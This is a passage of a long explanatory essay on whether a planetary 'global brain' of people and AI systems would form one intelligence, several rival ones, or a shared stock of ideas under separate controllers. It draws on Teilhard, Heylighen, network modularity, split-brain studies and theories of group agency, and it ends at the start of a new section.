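# Would a global brain be one intelligence or several? Arguments, and the evidence from cross-border flows of papers, code and models

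## The idea of a global brain and the question of its unity

"Global brain" is a name for the network of people, computers and communication links on Earth, regarded as a single system that processes information. Theorists who use the name mean it as more than a figure of speech. A brain remembers, learns and decides even though none of its cells understands anything. On their view, billions of people exchanging messages through machines do something similar, on a scale that no one person can survey. Francis Heylighen, a Brussels researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in complex systems), gave a much-used definition in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* in 2000. He added that no person, organisation or computer controls the network, and that any thinking it does goes on in all its parts at once.

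The term "global brain" usually appears with two others, "noosphere" and "superorganism". The French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin used "noosphere", from the Greek for mind, for a layer of thought that he believed was forming around the Earth, much as the biosphere is the layer of life. A superorganism is an organism whose parts are themselves organisms, with ant nests and beehives as the standard examples. What a single ant does makes sense only as a contribution to the colony's survival. People who speak of a global superorganism mean all of society, in which factories digest raw materials, roads and railways carry the products around, and the global brain is the nervous system.

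Heylighen himself, in *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* on the Principia Cybernetica Web, put human society closer to slime moulds and sponges, whose cells can live singly or together, than to true multicellular organisms. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history of the idea, he concluded that humanity is not yet a superorganism, because people compete and any cooperative arrangement among them attracts free riders, who take the benefits and contribute nothing.

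### From Spencer to Wright

Plato compared the classes of a city with the faculties of a mind, and Hobbes drew the state as a giant made up of men. In *The Social Organism* (1860), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer agreed that society resembles a living thing, but thought Plato and Hobbes were wrong to compare it with a human being in particular and to suppose that people build societies on purpose. He argued that societies grow. Nobody ordered Lancashire to make cotton or Staffordshire to make pottery; this division of labour arose as citizens pursued their own welfare.

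He then listed four similarities between societies and living bodies. Both start small and grow, both become more complex as they grow, their parts come to depend on one another until none can live without the rest, and the whole outlives its members. He also listed differences and explained most of them away, but he kept one. In an animal only a special tissue feels, whereas in a society every member feels and "the community as a whole has no corporate consciousness." So an animal's parts may rightly serve the whole, which can be happy or miserable, but the same is not true of citizens and their society.

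Spencer's examples of social organisms were individual nations. The idea of a single planetary system came later and grew at first out of ideas about libraries. In 1935 the Belgian Paul Otlet, a founder of what is now information science, imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened and let anyone read any part of it on a screen from an armchair. Three years later the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia with a large staff continually correcting its index. He expected this common memory to give people a common understanding and then a common purpose, and so lead to world peace.

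Wells wrote that exact and full copies of this brain could be kept in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa, as insurance against danger and interruption. The philosopher Susan Schneider opens *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) with this passage. The plan is in tension with his hopes for unity, because the governments of Peru and China could hold the same encyclopaedia and still want different things. Heylighen similarly complains that the whole encyclopaedic tradition tends to ignore the potential for conflict.

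Teilhard coined the term "noosphere" around 1925. He thought human minds must converge, and he described them, joined by telephone and radio, as forming a single thinking layer around the planet. The Catholic Church suppressed some of his writings, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955. Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, restated the idea more simply in his 1982 book *The Awakening Earth* and coined the phrase "global brain" for it.

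Some later arguments rested on a numerical coincidence. In the 1990s the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress, building on Russell, put the number of neurons in a brain at ten billion, about the number of people the Earth would soon have. He suggested that a system of that size, with fast enough communication, reaches a new level of organisation. Heylighen replied that the analogy is coarse and that the brain is usually estimated to have closer to a hundred billion neurons.

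The more technical line of work began with Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist. Around 1990 he, the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn and Heylighen set up the Principia Cybernetica Project, a collaboration to develop an evolutionary philosophy over the internet. In 1996 Heylighen and the mathematician Ben Goertzel added a Global Brain Group, which drew in most of the people then writing on the subject. Its members wanted mechanisms as well as metaphors. For example, Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen adapted Hebb's rule from neuroscience, under which the connection between two neurons strengthens when they fire in close succession. In their version, when a reader opened two web pages in close succession, the link between the pages gained weight, or a new link appeared if none existed. Readers no longer saw links that stayed weak. The web would reorganise itself around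 how people used it, without an editor.

In all these versions, humans do the thinking, and machines carry, store or sort what they think. In *The God Test* (2026), the American author Robert Wright instead combines Teilhard's vision with that of artificial intelligence, into a global brain "whose neurons increasingly consist not just of human brains but of AIs". He thinks this makes such a brain both easier to build and more dangerous. Wright notes that Teilhard died a few months before four researchers proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Teilhard foresaw computers that would speed up research, but apparently not computers that would rival human brains. In Undark's *Book Review*, the science journalist Anil Ananthaswamy highlighted the book's image of an AI system as a brain of brains, because it has absorbed a condensed version of what humanity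 has written. A network of such systems would be a "brain of brains of brains".

### A wide sense and a narrow one

It is easy to slide between two meanings of "global brain", and the question of how many there are looks quite different in each.

In the wide sense, which Heylighen's definition uses, the term covers all the people, machines and links on the network. In the narrow sense it covers only an artificial system that runs on the network. In 2000 Heylighen's narrow version was a web intelligent enough to give good advice, which users could follow or ignore. Schneider's version is more ambitious. She describes a global brain as a highly capable artificial system with worldwide reach that grows out of AI services working together. People become nodes in it when they exchange information with it through their phones and other devices. One of her examples is Alphabet, Google's parent company,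 whose search, mail, maps and documents might keep integrating until they formed an "Alphabet Global Brain".

A company's name in front of the phrase suggests that another company could have its own global brain, and Schneider writes of "one or more" such systems throughout. The wide sense implies that there is only one, but only because it draws the boundary around everybody on Earth. That doesn't show that the people and machines inside the boundary act together, just as the existence of a world economy doesn't show that the world has an economic plan.

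Heylighen considers whether the network could split into rival global brains, with federations of countries each building their own and exchanging as little as possible. He thinks this is conceivable and cites the Cold War as a partial precedent, but judges it very unlikely. So even in the wide sense of the term, whether there would be one global brain is a question for argument and evidence, not just definition.

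### How many things become one

Turchin called the process that is supposed to produce a global brain a "metasystem transition". *The Metasystem Transition*, which he and Joslyn wrote for Principia Cybernetica Web, defines it as the creation of a larger system S′ that unites some number of copies of any system S, perhaps with variations, and adds a mechanism to control how the copies behave and multiply. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S. If A was the highest activity before the transition, the new highest activity is the control of A. Turchin saw much of evolution as a series of such transitions: movement is the control of position, a simple reflex is the control of movement, and, several steps later, culture is the control of human thinking.

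The classic example is the origin of many-celled organisms. A single cell can survive on its own, but when it divides, its descendants may stay together. At first, little more than physical and chemical forces hold the cells together, with no organ controlling them. Later, cells specialise and form tissues, tissues form organs, and eventually hormones and nerves control the whole organism. A liver cell can no longer survive on its own, but it belongs to an organism that can do things no cell can, such as hunt.

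This definition's requirement of control is hard to apply to a global brain. Copies alone are not enough, since a pond full of algae contains many cells but no organism made of them. Yet Heylighen says that nobody controls the global brain. This is compatible with the definition, because in the early stages of the cell example the only control is that the cells stick together. Still, anyone who thinks the planet is going through a metasystem transition needs to explain what does the controlling. Heylighen, in work with the social scientist Donald Campbell, proposes shared culture. On their account, when members of a group communicate closely, the majority pressures the minority to follow its rules, and a free rider is usually alone. Groups with more cooperative rules outcompete the others. Heylighen expects cooperation to spread to more people as communication does.

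People who use this example seldom discuss the fact that cells formed many organisms, and that many of those organisms eat each other. Turchin and Joslyn give the formation of an army from conscripts as another typical metasystem transition. It joins individual conscripts, not whole societies, so many armies can exist at once. Even if people and machines are about to combine into something of a higher order, it does not follow that they will combine into only one such thing.

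### Models, weights and copies

If AI systems are among the neurons of a global brain, it matters how they come to share knowledge.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, and only to a small extent from rules that a programmer wrote. The weights set how strongly each unit in an artificial neural network acts on the next, and training determines their values. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, starts training with weights that are close to random. It predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The procedure repeats this over a large part of everything people have written.

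Training produces knowledge that no one typed in. Wright explains this with a chart that plots animals by deadliness and speed, on which a rattlesnake might sit at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). A language model builds a similar map with thousands of axes, on which "shoe" lies near "boot" and far from "tree". Engineers decide that the model will represent words as lists of numbers, but training determines the numbers. Wright also describes a 1986 experiment in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a network of only ninety units on facts from family trees. The network learned to separate nieces, sisters and daughters from nephews, brothers and sons, though nobody had specified sex as a relevant category.

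Once training ends, a model's weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, and cannot recall or change the copies afterwards. With a closed model, the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Customers send in questions and get answers, and the developer can end the service at any time.

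Distillation means training one model, the student, on a large number of answers from a strong model, the teacher, so that it produces similar answers. Companies do this with their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation requires only the teacher's answers, not its weights, so an outsider can also try it on a closed model, with or without the owner's consent. The student learns to do some of what the teacher can do, and then runs without it.

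Closed and open-weight models create very different ties between countries. A hospital that relies on a closed model in another country depends on the foreign developer every day, whereas one that has downloaded an open-weight model has much the same knowledge on its own computers and can keep using it if the two countries break off relations.

### Three possible answers

A global brain could be one system. In that case, the world's people and machines would eventually come under common control, with one decision process setting the goals and actions of all the parts. That process could be as spread out as a market, as long as it governed the whole.

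The network could instead divide into rival information systems, each run by a bloc (a large country or a group of countries) or a big company. Each system would have its own aims and exchange little traffic with the others. Heylighen once raised a more extreme version, in which the network mostly strengthens individual people and produces many "meta-beings" rather than the single super-being others expect.

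The third answer is that a global brain might have one shared stock of ideas but several controllers. This answer is less familiar, and people tend to mistake it for one of the other two. Researchers everywhere would read the same papers and use the same code, and their models would learn from much the same text and sometimes from each other. The owners of those models would still decide separately how to use them, perhaps against one another. Wells's encyclopaedia, with a copy in every region, is an early picture of this arrangement. Two hostile armies that train from the same manual similarly share ideas while remaining under separate control.

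The answers differ because sharing ideas, depending on each other and acting under common control are different relations, and any of them can be strong while the others are very weak. Two armies can share nearly everything they know about fighting without having a common commander. Two countries can depend on each other for grain and machine parts while their scientists barely correspond. If a laboratory in Beijing reads a paper on the day a laboratory in California posts it, that is evidence against the idea that the world has already split into sealed rivals. But it doesn't show whether there is a single system or a shared stock of knowledge under several controllers, because the paper would travel just as fast in either case.

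## What would make a planetary network one intelligence

We could test whether a network is one system by asking whether its parts are connected, whether they depend on each other, whether they are under common control, or whether the whole has a single stream of experience. Common control comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by one intelligence. Connection is much easier to measure, so evidence of connection can be mistaken for evidence of control.

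### Connection

Almost everyone on Earth is connected, at least indirectly, to almost everyone else, so a useful test has to compare the connections between groups with the connections inside them. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" when its subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it is affected by their overall level but not by the details.

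Simon's example is a building with perfect insulation in its outer walls, good insulation between its rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in any one room will be about equally warm after several hours, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will have nearly the same temperature. A forecast for this afternoon should therefore treat each room as a separate system, while a forecast for next month can treat the building as one.

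The number of systems in a planetary network depends on the timescale. If a discovery spreads through one bloc in a week but takes five years to reach another, the two blocs count as separate systems over a year and as a single system over a century.

Simon's definition does not say how weak "weakly" is. Network scientists put a number on it with a measure called modularity, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It isn't enough to look for the division with the fewest links between groups, as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains, because anyone can get that number down to zero by putting everybody in the same group. A meaningful division has fewer links between groups than chance would produce. In the version that Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, use, with slightly different letters, the formula is:

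Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

Q is the modularity of a particular division into groups, and Σ means adding up the value of the bracket for every group. Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number with both ends inside the group, and d is the number of link ends that belong to the group's members. A link inside the group therefore adds two to d, and a link to the outside adds one. L/m is the share of all links that fall inside the group, and (d/2m)² is the share that would fall there if the same link ends were paired at random.

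If two equal blocs have 1,000 links in total and 100 of them cross between the blocs, each bloc has 450 internal links. Each bloc then has 2 × 450 + 100 = 1,000 link ends, half of the network's 2,000. Its bracket is 450/1,000 − (1,000/2,000)² = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, so Q = 0.40 for the two blocs together. If only 30 links cross, each bloc has 485 internal links and still has half of the link ends, so each bracket is 0.485 − 0.25 = 0.235 and Q = 0.47. With no crossing links, Q is 0.50, the maximum for two groups. Q falls to zero at 500 crossing links, the number that would cross if people formed links without regard to blocs.

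Fortunato and Barthélemy write that a modularity (Q) above 0.3 or 0.4 is usually a clear sign of real groups, though they advise comparing it with the value for a random network of the same size. By that standard, two blocs still count as separate when a tenth of all links run between them. Q depends only on proportions, so if every kind of link becomes ten times as common, Q stays the same even though ten times as many messages cross the border. A rising Q between two countries may just mean that domestic traffic is growing faster than cross-border traffic.

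The measure has some successes. In the 1970s, a researcher recorded the friendships among the members of a karate club at an American university, and the club soon split in two over an internal dispute. Using only those friendships, Newman's method for finding the division with the highest Q put every member on the correct side. So the links in a network can show where it would split in a dispute before the split happens.

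Choosing the grouping with the highest Q can also miscount groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of thirty small groups, each with five members who all know each other, with a single link from each group to the next. Anyone looking at a drawing of it would count thirty groups, but that grouping gives Q = 0.876, while merging neighbouring groups into fifteen pairs gives 0.888. A program that looks for the highest Q therefore reports fifteen. The problem gets worse in larger networks. With a trillion links, such a program could merge two groups that each have nearly 700,000 internal links, even if only one link joined them. This hardly matters for two enormous blocs, but it does when counting smaller units such as companies.

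A deeper problem is that Q treats all links alike. Suppose no links cross between the two blocs until an engineer in one sends a colleague in the other a single file containing the weights of the world's best AI model. Q falls only from 0.50 to 0.499, although the second bloc may now be able to do nearly everything the first can. An analyst could give important links more weight, but would have to know beforehand which messages would matter. Simon's building avoids this problem because every unit of heat has the same effect, so an average is enough to describe how one room affects the next. Ideas differ too much in importance to be averaged in this way.

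Distance is another way to measure connection, and it can give the opposite answer. In *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard uses "diameter" for the average number of steps on the shortest path between two members of a network. He puts this at about 2.6 for the neurons of mammals from mice to whales. The figure stays constant because bigger brains have more connections per neuron, and he thinks it has to be small so that feedback reaches a neuron while the stimulus is still there. The usual figure for human acquaintances is about 6. Hibbard expects a machine that knows everyone to reduce it to about 2, because any two people would then have the machine as a common acquaintance.

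Suppose instead that each of two equal blocs has its own such machine, and that the only link between the blocs runs from one machine to the other. People in the same bloc are two steps apart and people in different blocs are three steps apart, so the average is about 2.5. Measured by diameter, this world is more tightly connected than a mouse's brain, but its modularity, Q, is very close to 0.50, which means it is almost completely divided. Neither number measures whether the two machines pass on the information they hold.

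### Mutual dependence

A different test is whether the parts could carry on without each other, regardless of how many links there are. Heylighen hesitated to call humanity a superorganism in his earlier writings, but in *The Global Superorganism* (2007) he argues that it is useful to model global society as one, and that global society is the only social system that fully qualifies.

Heylighen's argument starts from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who defined a living system as a network of processes that produces its own components. A cell, for example, constantly makes and recycles its own molecules. It takes in matter and energy from outside but arranges them itself. Heylighen calls such a system organisationally closed, meaning that each of its components is produced by other components of the system. Societies do something similar, since people and tools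 together produce more people and more tools.

A country is not closed, because it brings in people, machines and knowledge from abroad, even though it may make most of what it needs. Companies, communities and families also depend to some extent on organisation from outside. According to Heylighen, only global society as a whole is closed, which makes it the only full organism at the social level.

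The weak point is that Heylighen also allows degrees of closure. He has to, because animals must eat complex molecules that other organisms have built, and global society burns fuel that plants made millions of years ago. But if global society is still closed enough to be an organism, a continent-sized country that makes nearly everything it uses might be too. The number of organisms then depends on where one sets the threshold for closure.

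No country is closed at present, but that could change. Heylighen compares Britain's former colonies to the offshoots of a vine, which become separate plants once they have their own roots and lose their connection to the parent. He thinks distance is no longer enough to make a society independent, and suggests colonies on other planets as future offspring. But under his definition, a bloc on Earth that came to produce all its own essential components would also be a second organism, even if becoming self-sufficient was very expensive.

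Heylighen says that a society marks its boundary as an organism does, with an immune system that tells insiders from outsiders. This system consists of police, courts and armies, and he lists foreign enemies among the outside invaders it fights. But if global society is the only organism, foreign enemies are part of it. Armies defend countries, so by this criterion the world contains well over a hundred organisms, some of which treat each other as invaders.

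Even if all these problems have solutions and every country does depend on the rest, it doesn't follow that they form one mind. Many species of fig tree rely on a single species of wasp for pollination, and the wasp can breed only inside the figs. Neither would survive for long without the other, but the tree does not share the wasp's aims or perceptions.

Besides dependence, Heylighen points to the market, which he describes as a control system with no centre. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, which leads people to produce more of it and use less, much as a thermostat corrects a cold room. This coordinates strangers, and it is the best reason to think that trade amounts to more than dependence. But prices reflect what buyers want, and buyers may want incompatible things. If two governments arm against each other, the market will efficiently direct steel, chips and engineers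 to both, but neither will adopt any of the other's goals as a result.

### Common control

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group is an agent in its own right. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has goals for how things should be, and can act on the two together. A group can meet these conditions through its rules and procedures, without any group soul. A company, for example, can hold that demand is falling, aim to stay profitable, and close a factory.

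To be an agent, a group has to keep its judgements consistent, which is harder than it looks. Suppose three blocs run a joint computer network and have agreed to disconnect a data centre if and only if it is the source of an attack and disconnecting it would stop the attack. They vote as follows.

| | Is it the source? | Would disconnecting it stop the attack? | Disconnect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
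| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three blocs is consistent, yet majorities hold that the data centre is the source, that disconnecting it would help, and that they should leave it connected, which breaks the rule they all accepted. This is the "discursive dilemma". List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, gives every member equal influence, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question.

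One way out is to vote only on the first two questions and let those answers determine the third. The blocs then disconnect the data centre, although two of the three voted against doing so. List and Pettit think this gap between the group's judgement and its members' judgements makes the group worth treating as an agent, because the group has views of its own that a poll of its members on each question would not reveal.

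Common control of a planetary network would therefore take more than discussion, voting or even frequent agreement. Some process would have to turn what the parts know and want into a consistent set of aims, and the parts would have to act on those aims even when they would have decided otherwise on their own. If Bloc B can keep the data centre running after a vote to shut it down, the network isn't under common control.

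Control can also be limited to particular subjects. The world's network operators follow one system for assigning internet addresses, because messages would go astray if they didn't, even though many of them work in countries that are hostile to each other. They could be called a single agent for assigning addresses and many agents otherwise. A planetary network would count as one intelligence only if common control extended to the subjects its parts might otherwise fight over, such as weapons and the supply of computing power.

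A global brain could be controlled by people or by itself. Schneider calls it "leashed in" if an organisation controls it, and "autonomous" if it makes its own decisions and sets its own goals. Two leashed systems with different owners are separate systems, however much data they exchange. An autonomous system is harder to classify as one or several. Schneider thinks it could emerge from the interactions of AI services that belong to competing companies, and that no company or government would then have the authority or ability to control it. Such a system might control all its parts even while the companies that owned them remained competitors. Schneider says she cannot tell whether a global brain exists today.

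### Brains cut in two

In some people with severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of more than 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The operation removes most of the internal links from what was clearly one intelligence, so it helps show how connection and control do not always go together. The two hemispheres still share a body, a blood supply and the lower parts of the brain, so they depend on each other as much as before.

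The psychologist Roger Sperry and his colleagues first studied the operation in animals. *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* (Sperry, 1977) describes an experiment in which polarising filters let each hemisphere of a monkey see a different pattern in the same place at the same time. One hemisphere saw rewards for picking circles and avoiding crosses, while the other saw rewards for the reverse. Each hemisphere learned the rule it saw, even though the two rules contradicted each other.

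The experiments in humans relied on the fact that each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side and mostly controls the opposite hand, and that in most people only the left hemisphere can speak. When an experimenter flashed a picture on the left, patients typically said they had seen nothing, while the left hand picked out the matching object. A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but did not know why. Sperry also saw patients shake their heads or look annoyed when they heard themselves give an answer that the silent hemisphere knew was wrong. He concluded that the operation leaves "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium".

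His former student Michael Gazzaniga still defends a version of this view. But in everyday life the patients seem like one person. They behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged. Some laboratory results in Pinto and colleagues' *Split brain* (2017) also pointed towards unity. As expected, the two patients tested could not compare shapes on the left with shapes on the right. But they could report where an object was and how it was tilted, and could often recognise it, anywhere in their field of view. Answering with the left hand, the right hand or in words made no difference, even when they were confident of having seen the object. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

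Gazzaniga and three colleagues disagreed with that conclusion in *Unifying control over the body* (Volz et al., 2018). They argue that two minds could produce the same results if they had learned to signal to each other, which they call cross-cueing. The patients had lived with their divided brains for many years, and a tiny movement of the eyes or face would be enough to tell one hemisphere where the other had seen something. One patient, LB, could name any number from 2 to 9 flashed to his silent hemisphere, but took longer the larger the number was. He admitted that he counted under his breath until one number stood out. They also note that the surgeons left fibres lower in the brain intact, and that either hemisphere can guide either hand in simple pointing tasks.

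Their best example comes from the drawings of another patient, JW. When he saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if a single mind had combined the words. But when he saw "hot" and "dog", the hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a sausage in a bun. Each hemisphere had added its own word to the same piece of paper, and the bow and arrow looked like one idea only by luck. Joint products of rival blocs deserve the same suspicion, because a treaty text or a shared software library can look like the work of one mind when each side has simply added its part.

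Members of both camps later wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agree that perception is largely split in these patients, that the control of action seems more unified, at least under some conditions, and that the evidence does not settle whether there are one or two conscious agents. They mention that the number of agents may not be a whole number, or that two agents may share some experiences and decisions but not others. More recently, *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of a patient called DDC, found that his automatic processing was split, but that his processing seemed unified when the task forced him to respond deliberately.

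The review proposes an experiment in which a patient chooses freely among four options and shows the choice by imagining something specific, such as a particular activity. Researchers would then use a brain scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If there are two agents, their free choices should often differ. An observer could run a similar test on two blocs by looking at how they decide when nothing forces them to agree. Frequent disagreement would be good evidence of separate control, but agreement would be weaker evidence of shared control, since two blocs might choose alike only because their AI models had learned from similar data.

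The newest results are a further problem for any test that counts links. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports on three patients whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely, and a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one task, an experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who had to indicate the same place on the other hand. The three patients with complete cuts got 3 out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3 right. When they could answer with the touched hand, they got 7 out of 8, 26 out of 26 and 3 out of 4. BT got 10 out of 10 both ways.

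Bekir and colleagues expected BT to pass only the visual tasks, because his remaining strip normally connects the visual areas, but he passed every task, including those of touch and language. He is only one patient, and some earlier patients with similar remnants did show partial disconnection. However, one group of those patients was tested within six months of surgery, while BT was tested at least six years after his, which may have given his brain time to route other kinds of information through the strip. The three patients with complete cuts showed no sign of the unified control of action that Pinto and colleagues had reported, and Bekir and colleagues suspect that cross-cueing explains the difference.

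Judged only by the number of severed fibres, BT would be grouped with the other three patients. Similarly, two blocs with very little traffic between them could in principle work as one if they had used the remaining channel for years and built their habits around it. BT's hemispheres also have the advantage of sharing one body, so they cannot walk in different directions, and if one is hurt, so is the other. Two governments can gain a lot from each other's misfortunes, so there is much less reason to expect a narrow channel between them to serve a common purpose.

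### Unity of consciousness

Whether a planetary network would have experiences is a separate question from whether it would be intelligent. An ant colony finds short routes to food, but few people conclude that the colony feels hungry. De Haan and colleagues call a system's consciousness unified if all the experiences in it belong to one subject. A planetary network could fail this test by containing many subjects or by having no experiences of its own.

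The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory uses a quantity called phi to measure how far a system's parts form a whole. Under its exclusion rule, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. The parts of a brain exchange far more information with one another than people exchange with other people, so by this rule each person is conscious and the network is not. If the links between people became so tight that the network's phi exceeded that of every brain in it, the network would become conscious and the people would stop being conscious.

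The theory also implies that a split brain contains two conscious agents, which is one reason the dispute about split-brain patients matters. Recurrent processing theory, a rival, allows for a single mind to remain after the brain is split.

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that materialists, who hold that consciousness depends entirely on physical things and how they are organised, have no good reason to deny that a country can be conscious. They readily accept that rabbits are conscious, and would probably accept the same of an intelligent alien whose brain consisted of separate pieces in constant contact. Schwitzgebel points out that the United States takes in information, remembers, monitors itself and responds to threats through an enormous number of signals among its citizens. He finds the conclusion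 bizarre and offers it partly as a challenge to materialism. Nothing in the argument favours a single planetary mind. If it works for the United States, it presumably works for China too, and perhaps also for a larger system that contains them both, since Schwitzgebel rejects rules that forbid one conscious being from containing others.

### Where one network ends

All these tests assume that someone can say which people and machines make up the network. Schneider's "network identification problem" is that neither users nor specialists may be able to tell where the network they belong to begins and ends. The same app can feed several AI networks, each of which uses the data differently, so the networks overlap. Schneider also suspects that governments run secret "shadow megasystems", which draw on the data and services of public AI systems for security purposes. A person could then be part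 of several global brains without knowing how many.

More information could in principle resolve secrecy, but not overlap. Newman's method puts every member of a network in exactly one group. But a phone that gets its maps from one company and its messages from another, while a government agency copies both, belongs to three systems at once, so no single group is the correct one for it.

For common control, overlap matters less, because two companies can share millions of users and still have separate boards that make separate decisions. Secrecy matters more, because a private agreement between two owners, or a confidential government order to both, could put two systems under one controller. No visible link would have to change, so an outsider with a perfect map of the traffic would still count two systems.

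The table applies the tests to two rival blocs that trade with each other and read each other's papers, but make their decisions separately.

| Test | A network is one system if | The two blocs would count as |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Links between groups are about as common as chance would predict (Q near zero), over the period in question | One or two, depending on the share of links that cross and the period |
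| Mutual dependence | No part of it could produce all its own essential components | One, until either bloc becomes self-sufficient |
| Common control | One decision process sets the goals and actions of all the parts | Two |
| Unity of consciousness | All the experiences in it belong to one subject | Billions of subjects on integrated information theory; on Schwitzgebel's argument, perhaps also one for each country and one for the whole |

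## The arguments that it would be one

Two blocs that trade and read each other's papers but make decisions separately count as two systems by the test of common control. There are four main arguments that such blocs would still become one. Teilhard thought that the roundness of the Earth would press humanity together. Heylighen expected the slower of two rivals to open up to the faster. The economist Michael Kremer gave evidence that larger connected populations invent more, which would favour joining up. Wright believes that AI is too dangerous for countries to manage alone.

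### Pressed together on a sphere

Teilhard studied fossil mammals and knew how their family trees branch. A successful group soon splits into several species, which specialize by evolving hooves, wings or burrowing claws and then split again. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), he argued that humans broke this pattern. His reasoning comes down to four premises.

1. Other lineages split into separate species that never rejoin.
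2. Humans can reflect on their own thoughts and communicate them, so their branches mix again instead of splitting.
3. The Earth is a closed sphere, and as people multiply and travel faster, they cannot get away from each other.
4. Creatures that can communicate and cannot get away from each other eventually unite.

The best support for the claim that human branches rejoin comes from the British biologist Julian Huxley, for whom Teilhard wrote a later essay on the subject. Huxley explained in *The Uniqueness of Man* (1941) that animal evolution usually diverges. Groups become isolated and grow more different until they can no longer interbreed. He called human evolution "reticulate", or net-like. Human groups that had begun to diverge met again through migration and had children together, so there is still only one human species, while other dominant types of animal have split into hundreds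 or thousands.

Huxley thought this mattered for culture as well as bodies. Ants are divided into several thousand species, each confined to its own way of life. Even if ants could pass on what they learned, he wrote, they could not have a single worldwide tradition. Humans can have one because any human group can learn what any other knows.

This is a good argument that a shared stock of ideas is possible, and Huxley sensibly drew little more from it. Members of one species can still kill each other in large numbers, even if they have learned much the same physics, as the crews of the bombers and anti-aircraft guns had in October 1940. Huxley wrote the book's preface that month in the basement shelter of the London Zoo, to the sound of the guns.

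Teilhard went further, because he thought the pressure would keep rising. *The Phyletic Structure of the Human Group* (1951), the essay he wrote for Huxley, compares humanity to a wave that enters a sphere at the south pole and travels north. The wave has more and more room until it reaches the equator, then less and less. For some thirty thousand years, people spread into empty land. Teilhard believed they had recently crossed the equator, and that "the age of civilisations has ended, and that of one civilisation is beginning."

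Part of his case was that humanity had never been so prolific, which is less convincing now because the growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s. This doesn't refute his argument, since he also counted each person's reach as a source of pressure. That reach has kept growing, and someone with a phone can now affect people on every continent within hours.

The last premise, that contact leads to union, is the weak point. Neighbours have more chances to cooperate than strangers do, but also more to quarrel about. Teilhard expected this objection, because he finished *A Great Event Foreshadowed* in Peking on Christmas Day 1945, a few months after the Second World War ended. He replied that wars bind nations together even though nations fight them to get free of each other, and he called the two world wars "two successive turns of the screw". The second had moved armies from one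 hemisphere to the other, scattered refugees across the world, put airfields on remote Pacific islands and given everyone the same news to worry about.

He was right that the war increased contact, but everything on his list is a kind of connection or dependence, and none of it is evidence that the former enemies had begun to decide things together. He conceded that people had never detested each other more than they did then, even as everything was driving them closer. He answered that union has two phases. Circumstances first force people together, and then people understand what is happening and come to want it.

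Teilhard cited a new type of person, common among scientists and airmen, as evidence that the second phase had begun. Such people care more about the Earth's future than its present, and he said they recognise each other at once, whatever their country, creed or class. He said he had experienced this a hundred times. But many of the physicists who felt this kinship before the war worked on weapons for opposing governments during it. Sympathy between researchers is real and helps papers circulate, but it did not give them control over what their governments did with the results.

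Teilhard also made a prediction that we can check. In 1947 he wrote that only "two great human blocks" still faced each other, and he asked whether it wasn't inevitable that they would coalesce. Over the next half-century, one of them broke up. The Soviet Union became fifteen countries, several of which have since fought each other. A defender could fairly say that fifty years is too short a test, because Teilhard thought humanity might take several million years to reach its final unity. He also admitted that no centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared that could do for humanity what the "I" does for brain cells. But rival blocs could come and go many times within a process that slow, so the argument is useless for the next few centuries.

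The image of the sphere rests on a supposed law of nature. Teilhard believed that matter, given enough time, arranges itself into ever more complex groupings with ever deeper consciousness, and that compression speeds this up. Evolutionary biologists generally explain as adaptation what he saw as ascent, and the biologist Peter Medawar wrote a scathing attack on *The Phenomenon of Man*, the book in which Teilhard set out his system at length. Without the law, the argument has only Huxley's observation about a single species and the fact that the planet carries more and more messages. Teilhard himself thought the impulse to split into new types was secretly stronger than ever. He expected convergence to overcome it, but he did not measure the strength of either.

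### The slower bloc opens up

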